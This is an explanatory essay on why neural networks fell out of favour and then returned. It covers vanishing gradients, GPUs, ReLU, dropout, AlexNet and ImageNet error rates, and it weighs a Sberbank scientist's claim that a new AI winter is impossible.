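Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks, but that interest later faded. Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, dates the first revival to the mid-1980s, when Rumelhart and James McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a book on networks with many layers. By the late 1990s, most machine learning researchers thought that support vector machines had superseded neural networks. These classifiers look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, and their training reliably finds the best one. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, Hinton recalled the popular explanation for the decline, which was that backpropagation couldn't make use of many layers except in convolutional networks.

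Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analysed the real difficulty behind this in 1991. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than ¼, so in a chain of logistic units with weights of 1, the error signal shrinks to a quarter or less at each layer. After ten layers, less than a millionth of it is left, and the early layers hardly learn.

Markov attributes the eventual success of neural networks to more computing power, more data and new models. He is persuasive on data. He says that anyone who wanted to teach a machine Russian in the late 1970s could have made students type out *War and Peace* for a year and still had a tiny sample of the language, a problem the internet later solved.

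The case for computing power is just as good. Graphics processors, chips designed for video games, do many multiplications at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. According to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen's online textbook, training a network to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, took weeks on the most advanced machines of 1998, while a graphics processor gets much better results in under an hour. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Schmidhuber's group, came close to a controlled test of computing power, because nothing about their model was new. They used plain backpropagation on a graphics processor to train an ordinary network with up to five hidden layers on many slightly distorted copies of the digits. It got only 0.35% of the test digits wrong, a record at the time.

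New models are the weak part of Markov's list. His examples are convolutional networks and the LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, but by his own dating both were more than a decade old when the boom began. In 1989 LeCun trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. It had 9,760 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 digits. Such networks need few weights because they apply the same small set at every position in the picture, which is also part of why they avoided the problems of other deep networks.

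Markov leaves out improvements in training. In later talks Hinton gave four reasons for the earlier failures: too little labelled data, computers that were far too slow, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong kind of curve for a unit's output. Markov lists only the first two. The rectified linear unit turned out to be a better choice than the logistic curve. It outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the error signal passes through without shrinking.

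Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton combined all of this in AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its eight layers had about 60 million adjustable weights, some 6,000 times as many as LeCun's network. Training it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories took five or six days on two graphics processors. In a smaller test, Krizhevsky's team found that rectified units reached a given error rate six times faster than units with an older curve. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, so that no unit can rely too heavily on another.

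A program in the contest makes five guesses per picture and fails if none is right. Markov's figures hold up fairly well against the winning entries:

| Year | Markov's figure | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | none | 25.8% |
| 2012 | none | 15.3% |
| 2014 | 7% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | just over 4% | 3.6% |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%. AlexNet's lead came partly from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional pictures; a single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Markov dates the breakthrough to 2011, but that year's winner did not use a convolutional network.

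Markov also says that machines first matched people at recognising images in 2015, based on a human error rate of about 5%. *Intro to neural networks and backpropagation* (Avdiushenko, 2023) gives the same human error rate. That figure comes largely from one person, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories (which include more than a hundred breeds of dog) and then got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong. A second volunteer with less practice got 12% wrong. Machines had already beaten people on a narrower task in 2011, when a set of convolutional networks from Schmidhuber's group misread 0.54% of German traffic signs, compared with 1.16% for people.

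### Could interest collapse again?

In December 2025 Markov told Наука и инновации that a market correction was probably inevitable, but that a new AI winter was impossible because AI had become part of everyday life. He pointed to search engines, phone cameras and voice interfaces. Hinton had made a similar argument in *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews. Hinton said that people had overhyped backpropagation in the 1980s, but that AI had since done great things, so it couldn't all be hype.

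The late 1990s are a problem for Markov's argument. Companies were using backpropagation to detect credit-card fraud, as Hinton mentions in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, but machine learning researchers turned away from it anyway. A technology can be in everyday use without attracting money or talent to research on it. Today's AI is vastly more useful than those fraud detectors, which makes a collapse much less likely, but calling one "impossible" overstates the case.

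Markov's technical forecast was more guarded. He expected the gains from adding data and computing power to shrink gradually, partly because digitised data was growing more slowly than computing power. He expected models to keep improving by other means, such as artificial training data, a better order of training examples and several AI agents working together. He also listed physical limits on computation, including Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. These limits rule out endless growth in intelligence, but we can't infer much from them about how fast AI can improve before it reaches them. Markov himself observes that the human brain runs on just 20 watts.

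A year later, no AI winter had come. *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank and so Markov's boss, said AI had made progress that year of a kind not seen in the previous three. Gref has AI products to sell, but he is right that progress has sped up. This supports Markov's view on the winter, but there is no sign yet of the diminishing returns he expected.
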